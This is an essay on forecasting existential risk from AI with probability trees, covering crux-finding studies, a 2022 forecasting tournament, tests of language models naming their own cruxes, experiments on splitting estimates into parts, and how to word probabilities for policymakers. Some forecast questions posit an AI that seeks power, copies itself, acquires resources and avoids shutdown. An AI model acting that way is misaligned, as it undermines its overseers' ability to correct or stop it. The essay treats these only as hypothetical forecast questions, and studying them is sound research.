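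A separate team turned the answers into 75 yes-or-no questions that could be settled later. For example, one expert had suggested the arrival of AI that fits Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. The team asked whether Carlsmith would say, by 2030, that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. This is easier to check than the original, but the answer depends on a philosopher's opinion instead of directly on whether the system exists. The team also adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable.

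### What the ratings showed

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, giving snap forecasts that the team used as a filter. They then spent about 20 minutes each on a much smaller set. In the end the team had careful ratings of 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. These are some of the results:

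| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people, which no human intended, and experts think the response hasn't reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.3% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting housing or work | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.7% |
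| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | Interviews | 1.6% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.3% |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.3% |

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

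Despite their ninefold advantage, the interview questions still scored low. Those for 2030 captured about 1.2% of the maximum on average, and the best question for any date captured about 6%. The questions from forecasting platforms were also easy to beat, because people there choose questions they find interesting, and nobody had selected these for what they reveal about extinction. The comparison also favoured the interview questions because the team had picked most of them for doing well in the one-minute round, which partly involved the same eight people.

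The ranking of individual questions is even less reliable. One superforecaster gave the second question in the table only a 0.5% chance of coming true, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it did. That event therefore accounted for half of this person's total risk (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005), and the question captured 25% of the person's maximum. Without this person, the average would drop from 3.6% to about 0.5%. The top question's rank also depends on one strong opinion, and the one-minute filter had eliminated the question before the team brought it back for a later survey.

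Eleven experts also rated the questions, with four to six answering each one. They put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Their best question, whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070, captured 14.7% of the maximum. On average, they would multiply their risk estimate by 1.5 if the answer was yes. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8, perhaps because they thought such a world would probably have no AGI at all. The experts' questions for 2050 and later averaged 5.9%, against 0.6% for 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much soon.

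Forecasters can learn far more from several signs together than from one. Seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions. If all four bad events happened, they would raise their risk estimate almost 11-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%. If none did, they would cut it to about a third of the starting figure. Their average starting estimate had risen from 0.25% since the main survey because two of them had roughly quadrupled theirs. Recent news or thinking through the combinations may explain the increase.

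The sample's makeup is a bigger problem than its size. Thirteen of the 21 experts interviewed put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. All the experts who rated questions were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so we can't tell whether the groups' ratings differed because of expertise or pessimism. The snap forecasts predicted the careful ones poorly, especially for experts, because members and collaborators of the research team had stood in for the experts in the snap round. Value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do.

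The method also takes a lot of work. It required more than 20 interviews, and experts who were happy to talk for an hour were much less keen to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. For someone with a small budget, the most useful part is probably the script, with the missing question about likelihood added.

### Sceptics and worried experts work together

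FRI also ran a project in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work on a question together. Eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) met eleven people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The two groups looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main issue.

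Over eight weeks, the two groups argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each participant had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among the concerned. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

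Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both sides could summarise most of each other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the other side, left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Yet the sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so both groups were multiplying a long chain of probabilities, one for survival and the other for extinction.

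The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. The median person in either group would learn nothing from the answers to some popular questions, such as whether US economic growth would average 4% or more and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI models.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

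Each group's own best 2030 question was whether people like them would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Both are reasonable to watch, but neither identifies the evidence that would persuade the superforecasters or the researchers.

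Rosenberg and colleagues also list "red flags", unlikely events that would cause large updates, like the leaked design. If AI killed people in two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The sceptics gave this scenario only about a 0.2% chance, so it scored poorly as a crux.

The concerned group's answers about the same pair of disasters are harder to interpret. In a ten-minute exercise, their median estimate rose to 37% if the disasters happened. In another version, which took them about an hour, it fell to 17%. Without the disasters, it was about 23% in both versions. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also frighten people into acting. When a reader of the conditional trees study asked about this, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that how a disaster is defined may matter, since experts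 might expect a weaker public response to AI that locks people out of their bank accounts than to AI that kills them. Anyone asking such a question should find out which of the two effects respondents have in mind.

### Measuring whether a question would settle an argument

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer. Value of discrimination measures how much less they would expect to disagree once they knew the answer. The two officials from the start of the report can illustrate it. They disagree only about the chance that the safeguards around D fail, which the first puts at 20% and the second at 2%:

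| | First official's P(X) | Second official's P(X) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6% | 1.5% | 4.5 |
| If the safeguards fail | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| If there is no safeguard failure | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 |
| If D arrives | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| If D never arrives | 2% | 2% | 0 |

Whether the safeguards fail is an almost perfect crux, because the two officials would nearly agree once they knew the answer. Learning whether D arrives wouldn't narrow the gap on average. Both officials give it a 50% chance, so the average gap afterwards would be (9 + 0) / 2 = 4.5 points, the same as today.

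FRI's version of the measure has three steps:

1. Calculate today's disagreement, as how much each person's expected logarithmic score would improve by adopting the other's probability, if the other were right.
2. Calculate the disagreement that would remain after a yes and after a no, and average the two. The weights come from a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, using the geometric mean of odds.
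3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

The result is positive if the two people expect to converge and negative if they expect to diverge. On this measure, learning whether the safeguards fail removes over 99% of the officials' disagreement, while learning whether D arrives increases it on average. A gap between 10% and 1% counts more than twice as much as one between 6% and 1.5%.

If two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect that learning whether it happens will bring them closer on average, because each person's possible future estimates already average out to their current one. They can expect to converge only if they also disagree about the event's probability. The officials do, giving a safeguard failure 10% and 1%. Participants also disagreed on the METR question, with the median concerned participant giving it a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Someone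 looking for cruxes should therefore start with events to which the two sides give different probabilities.

That helps explain why near-term questions did so little to close the gap between the two groups. For a single 2030 question to close most of a gap between 0.12% and 20%, the groups would have to disagree greatly about its answer and agree about what that answer would mean for 2100. In the METR case, a yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

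### Agreement over a longer period

The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
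| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The third row changes both the outcome and the deadline, so we can't tell from it alone which matters more. The second row changes the outcome but keeps the deadline, and there the groups still differ by a factor of 32. This suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from timing. The sceptics expected very capable AI this century but thought it would take several more centuries to displace humans.

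A tree that ends in 2100 therefore makes the sceptics look almost unconcerned, although many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high. It also hides a useful crux: what happens between the arrival of very capable AI and the loss of human control. Someone building a tree for both groups could add a fork at that point and calculate the tree's probabilities for several end dates.

### Comparing whole models

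In both FRI projects, people rated a shared list of questions. The blog essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, suggests that a shared list can hide the real disagreement, because people use different concepts to model the world. Arjun might use a single concept of "institutional competence" to judge how governments would handle any crisis, while Bernice judges each crisis separately. Two questions that seem almost identical to Arjun may then both be essential to Bernice.

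The proposed remedy is for each person to draw a tree and then assign probabilities to the other's. If Arjun uses Bernice's tree and gets his usual total, they probably disagree about the probabilities. If he gets something very different, her tree may include a consideration he had forgotten, or leave out one he relies on.

The essay scores questions with nearly the same formula as before, but it doesn't require people's answers to be consistent, so a question gets credit if thinking about it changes someone's overall estimate. This rewards questions that make people think, but it can also reward irrelevant ones. Suppose someone starts at 6%, thinks about an event, and then says 10% whether or not it happens. Learning whether the event happened wouldn't change this person's new estimate, yet the formula gives the question 0.017 bits, or 5% of the maximum, which is close to what FRI's best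 questions scored. A builder should record the new estimate of 10% and recalculate the score from there.

The essay also reports a small test at a 2023 forecasting event. Half the participants wrote crux questions for hard problems, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half rated them. The raters also saw questions from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which questions came from the model. On average, they found the model's questions more informative.

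### Can language models name their own cruxes?

Finding the branches that matter most would take much less labour if a model could reliably identify what its forecasts depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, using forecasts that models made in February and March 2026. They ran each forecasting question many times and defined a crux as a factual question that the runs answered differently and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They then compared three ways to find cruxes: asking a model in advance, extracting them from a single run, and comparing many runs in pairs.

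The researchers used 15 questions from Metaculus, with about 30 runs each, and 59 college basketball games, with nine runs each. The cruxes that models predicted in advance matched the ones their runs actually differed on less often than if the researchers had shuffled the labels at random. For example, on whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that the forecasts would depend on whether the company kept enough cash. But if the assessment of the cash is the same in every run, it can't explain why the forecasts differ, while differing assessments of how much a rival airline's recent bankruptcy mattered could.

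On the Metaculus questions, the predicting model may have been at a disadvantage because it hadn't seen the web search results that the runs relied on. It had no such disadvantage on the basketball games, where it had all the scouting reports in advance. Reading a single run worked better than asking in advance but still missed many cruxes. For the basketball games, five of the nine runs revealed 61% of the distinct cruxes found across all nine, and seven revealed 83%.

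Most of the forecasts came from small models, so larger ones may do better. But Reber and colleagues also cite CruxBench, a separate benchmark that scores a model's chosen crux by how far the answer to that crux moves a prediction market. The strongest model on it scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that chose the timing at random.

These results are consistent with the 2023 test, where people judged which questions would inform *them*. A model can suggest good questions for a human forecaster and still be poor at predicting what its own forecasts will depend on. Someone using a model to help build a tree should therefore have it fill in the tree in many separate runs and look for the branches where the answers differ. This will miss any assumption that all the runs share. For example, if the model assumes in every run that the safeguards around D will hold, its answers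 on that branch will agree, and the comparison won't flag the branch, however much of the risk depends on it.

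## How well such estimates have held up

In 2022, a group of superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and a group of AI experts put it at 3%. Nobody would be left to check these estimates if humans went extinct. If humans survive to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which group was right, because both expected survival. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would then favour the lower one by 50.7% to 49.3%.

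An insurer can test a risk estimate against many policies. If each of 100 separate policies had a 3% chance of a claim in a given year, there would be at least one claim 95% of the time. If the chance were 0.38%, there would be at least one only 32% of the time, so a single year would be quite informative about which estimate was right. There is only one humanity, so the evidence about a long-run tree has to be indirect. People can check how the early branches turned out, how the same forecasters did on other questions, and how well the method works on questions with known answers.

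### The 2022 tournament

The two figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants and 172 questions. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, describes four stages in which people refined their forecasts and their written reasons in teams, with prizes for good reasons. These were the median answers on AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
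|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups' estimates in the last row differ by a factor of eight, so at least one group is off by a factor of 2.8 or more.

Karger and colleagues had warned that March that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored well if those predictions were accurate.

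People who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts (only five people). The lower figures might therefore be better, but predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. Superforecasters also beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

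Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when their forecasts wouldn't be tested soon. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts could also reflect a sincere belief that AI is safe until it becomes much more capable.

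### What had come true by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that did happen:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
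| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this treats the results as independent. All four reflect unexpectedly fast progress in AI, and if they amount to one surprise, the evidence is closer to 2.5 to 1.

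Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology, so neither group appears to be more accurate in general.

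Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

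The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. That success is a poor reason to trust the rule in a probability tree for existential risk, because a forecaster who always predicts "no catastrophe" will be right every time until the first catastrophe.

FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, which is the most important result for long-run trees. There could still be a weak link, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The two groups also gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so those questions couldn't show which group was more accurate. For now, nobody can use the tournament's scores to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

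More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so if he has, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI is moving.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The record since then is worse for people who expected slow progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026:

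| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
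| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

In his two benchmark forecasts, Todd expected faster progress than most people did. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

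He blames his errors on two mistakes. He wasn't sure the 2024 speedup in progress would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who extends a trend to estimate an early branch also has to choose which trend to follow and which scale to measure it on.

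Todd chose which forecasts to score, and they all cover the same 18 months. A period of fast progress favors forecasters who expected it. *AI 2027*, a scenario describing a very rapid path to superintelligence, was still too bullish about the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work on the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they found that its quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

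### Being wrong about speed and being wrong about danger

The items on Todd's list mostly measure what AI can do, and hardly any measure danger. He and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment. So people underestimated AI's capabilities but got some of the consequences about right.

In the example tree, the branch about speed is whether D arrives. If D arrives, the total rises to 10%, but this does not change the evidence for the 20% chance that safeguards fail or the 50% chance that catastrophe follows.

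The tournament has some evidence on how much of the disagreement about AI is about speed. In a survey afterwards, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Hadshar gives these medians for the people who answered:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
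| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The comparison is rough because the follow-up questions were about extinction in general, without specifying AI as the cause. But assuming that AGI arrives on time narrows the gap only from ninefold to sixfold. Extending the period by another century narrows it much more, which is consistent with FRI's later project, where it found agreement between sceptics and worried experts about longer periods.

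Superforecasters who now accept that AGI is coming by 2070 should, by their own answers, roughly quadruple their estimates to about 1%, but they needn't move to 6%. Some of the arguments for low numbers in the tournament were about speed, for example that further progress might need new breakthroughs, and those have held up poorly. Others were that an AI would struggle to kill people in very remote places, that humans would defend themselves, and that nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems, and a high score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't refute any of these.

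How soon AI arrives can still affect the danger indirectly. Some participants expected AI safety research to keep growing until it was good enough, and an early arrival leaves less time for that. Anyone who relied on that argument should also revise a probability late in the tree.

### Experiments on splitting a question

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested whether splitting a question into parts improves the answer. They divided 151 students at random into two groups. Half estimated quantities directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The others estimated the parts (population, share of people who smoke, cigarettes per day and so on), and the researchers did the arithmetic.

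The true figure for tobacco was 1.8 billion pounds. Across all the classes tested, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those made by splitting the question into parts. Splitting was less accurate in one of 13 comparisons. It barely improved estimates of the number of American families, which students could already guess to within a factor of about 1.3.

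Nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting can also do harm. They gave ten problems to 280 people. The table shows the typical factor by which the answers were wrong, so 1 would be perfect:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
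| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting a problem into parts improved estimates on five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions, but worsened them on three of the four with small answers. People have little feel for huge numbers. Even the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards in a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the wrong figure.

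MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting an estimate into parts to work. The whole has to be hard to estimate directly, the parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts must not all be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The immigration problem did not meet the last two conditions, and splitting it made the answers almost ten times worse.

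*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) asked people for whole distributions instead of single figures. It found that splitting a question into parts brought no significant gain in accuracy or calibration, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. People underestimated the quantities when they answered directly and overestimated them when they answered in parts. Critics of long chains expect splitting to make estimates too low, but this study tested quantities, and a chain of probabilities can only shrink as it gets longer.

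*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) is the closest test of a probability tree. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event. The conditional method produced more accurate answers, which also changed less when the students repeated the test. It seems to have worked by averaging out random errors and making the answers less extreme.

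Less extreme answers are an improvement when people are overconfident, but they could easily be worse when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. The study also tested one related event at a time, which is very different from estimating six stages that lead to an event in 2070. The best guide to whether a risk tree will help is probably whether its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. "Will D arrive by 2040?" is easier to answer than "Will there be a catastrophe?", but it is much less clear that "Will catastrophe follow once the safeguards have failed?" is easier.

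### Reviewing the methods

Whether anyone has a good method for such questions is a matter of dispute. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about how probable various existential threats are, and rated ten methods. These are five of them:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
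|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models, including chains of conditional probabilities | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Structured group methods, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are informal opinions about the methods and don't measure how accurate the estimates were. Nobody had even used a Bayesian network for existential risk at the time. Beard and colleagues also found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

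Two teams estimated the chance that laboratory research that makes flu viruses more dangerous would start a pandemic. Although both used the same simple model, in which someone catches the virus in the laboratory and biosecurity then fails, their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues doubted that a good record on short-term questions could show whom to trust on unprecedented ones, because they saw no obvious way to work out how the two were related. Researchers later looked for a relationship in the tournament's results and didn't find one.

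Seth Baum replied, in comments summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, that the review had treated probability separately from severity. Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war requires estimating both the chance of a war and the chance that it would be severe enough to cause one. Most of the studies in the review hadn't estimated the second, which corresponds to the later branches of a probability tree.

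Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use. He concluded that good numbers take a lot of work, which isn't always worthwhile if no decision depends on them. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off in a further reply, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but thought the field could easily improve both quality and ease of use. Their review had already suggested some easy improvements, such as writing down the reasoning and stating how uncertain each figure is. Those wouldn't have closed a gap of ten million, but they would have made its source easier to find.

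### Why the estimates vary so much

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks gaps like that should be expected, partly because a probability has no obvious lower limit. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong a guess can be. But a probability estimate of 1 in 1,000 could be too high by a factor of a million, with no similar check on the person who made it.

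Good data on small disasters doesn't make extinction estimates much more reliable either. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls closely followed a power law, and extends the curve to the whole human race, which gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the data cover three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower, and future weapons could make it much higher.

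Another reason is misplaced humility. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He doesn't want to sound overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high. titotal adds that a prominent person's guess can become the respectable answer in a community as others adjust theirs towards it, so ten people who all say 5% may not have reached that figure independently.

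These explanations don't show which way the errors go overall. Humility of this kind raises the estimated probability of a rare disaster, while the ordinary assumption that tomorrow will be like today lowers it. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them, which is also an argument against basing policy on them. That conclusion is hard to dispute for a final figure given without a margin of error, but it is too harsh for the parts of a tree that can be corrected in light of events, such as the four AI forecasts in the tournament.

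### Early branches and late ones

For an early branch, the record supports extending the current trend first, since individual forecasters didn't beat it, then asking several people and taking the median. For AI, the range should leave plenty of room for faster progress. It should also leave some room for slower progress, because the same forecasters might now overcorrect and AI trends may not continue.

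The late branches have no comparable record, and success on the early ones doesn't show that a forecaster will be right about the late ones. Someone who foresaw the FrontierMath scores has no special authority on whether AI would kill everyone, and neither does a superforecaster with years of good political forecasts. If D arrives in the example tree, the two officials who disagree about its safeguards will get identical scores, since both gave D a 50% chance, and their estimates of 20% and 2% will remain untested.

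People who build these trees can test some of the intermediate steps early. Within a few years, it could be clear whether safeguards fail in smaller incidents, whether companies hand critical systems to AI, and whether governments respond to the first accidents. The conditional trees study looked for questions of this kind. Anyone who records dated forecasts for them can at least check the tree's intermediate estimates.

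The end of the tree will remain a matter of judgment. Even if someone forecast the arrival of D perfectly, the builder's range for the chance that safeguards then fail would still be 5% to 50%. If the chance that such a failure leads to catastrophe is held at the builder's 50%, the risk of catastrophe ranges from 2.5% to 25%, and that 50% is also open to question.

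## Presenting a tree to policymakers

Most policymakers will read only a summary of a tree. Whoever writes it has to decide whether to use words or numbers, whether to give one figure or a range, how much of the tree to show, and which caveats to keep. A bad summary can damage a study, as happened with the *Reactor Safety Study*, whose executive summary the NRC disavowed.

### Words for odds

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department planner asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. They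 had approved the phrase without a shared understanding of what it meant, and had been approving similar wording for five months.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave odds for five phrases. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5. They had started with 11 phrases, but decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Kent also wanted to reserve "possible" for important events that nobody could put odds on, and to ban phrases like "distinctly possible". Colleagues he nicknamed the "poets" thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing the table in every estimate. A survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms.

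Intelligence agencies did eventually adopt tables like Kent's. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has since 2015 paired seven phrases with percentages, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). British analysts have a seven-phrase "yardstick", which appears in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has its own scale. The same probability can get quite different words:

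| Probability | Kent's table | IPCC | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Ord's figure for nuclear war) | No phrase | Exceptionally unlikely | Remote chance |
| 6% (the example tree) | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 17% (Ord's total) | No phrase | Unlikely | Highly unlikely |

"Almost certainly not" sounds far more reassuring than "very unlikely", though both describe a probability of 6%. The UK yardstick doesn't distinguish 6% from 17%, and "remote chance" covers everything from 5% down to one in a billion. That may not matter much for estimates about airfields and invasions, but existential risk estimates cluster at the bottom of the scale, where these tables have the fewest terms.

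### What readers make of the words

Publishing a table doesn't mean that readers will use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability that its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. Two more saw a range printed beside each phrase, and for one of these the ranges were narrower than the official ones. These were the median estimates:

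| Phrase | Official meaning | No range beside the phrase | Range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numerical ranges, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Printing the ranges cut the share of estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%. Letting people look up the ranges in a table helped less.

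The figures for "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem. One of the sentences that used the phrase said that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent, and a reader who missed the "not" would have given a very high number. Someone summarising a tree can avoid this misreading by always stating the chance of the bad outcome.

The basic result held up in a later survey with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, which Budescu (2016) describes in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readings matched the official meaning when the phrases appeared without numbers, and 40% did when numbers were included.

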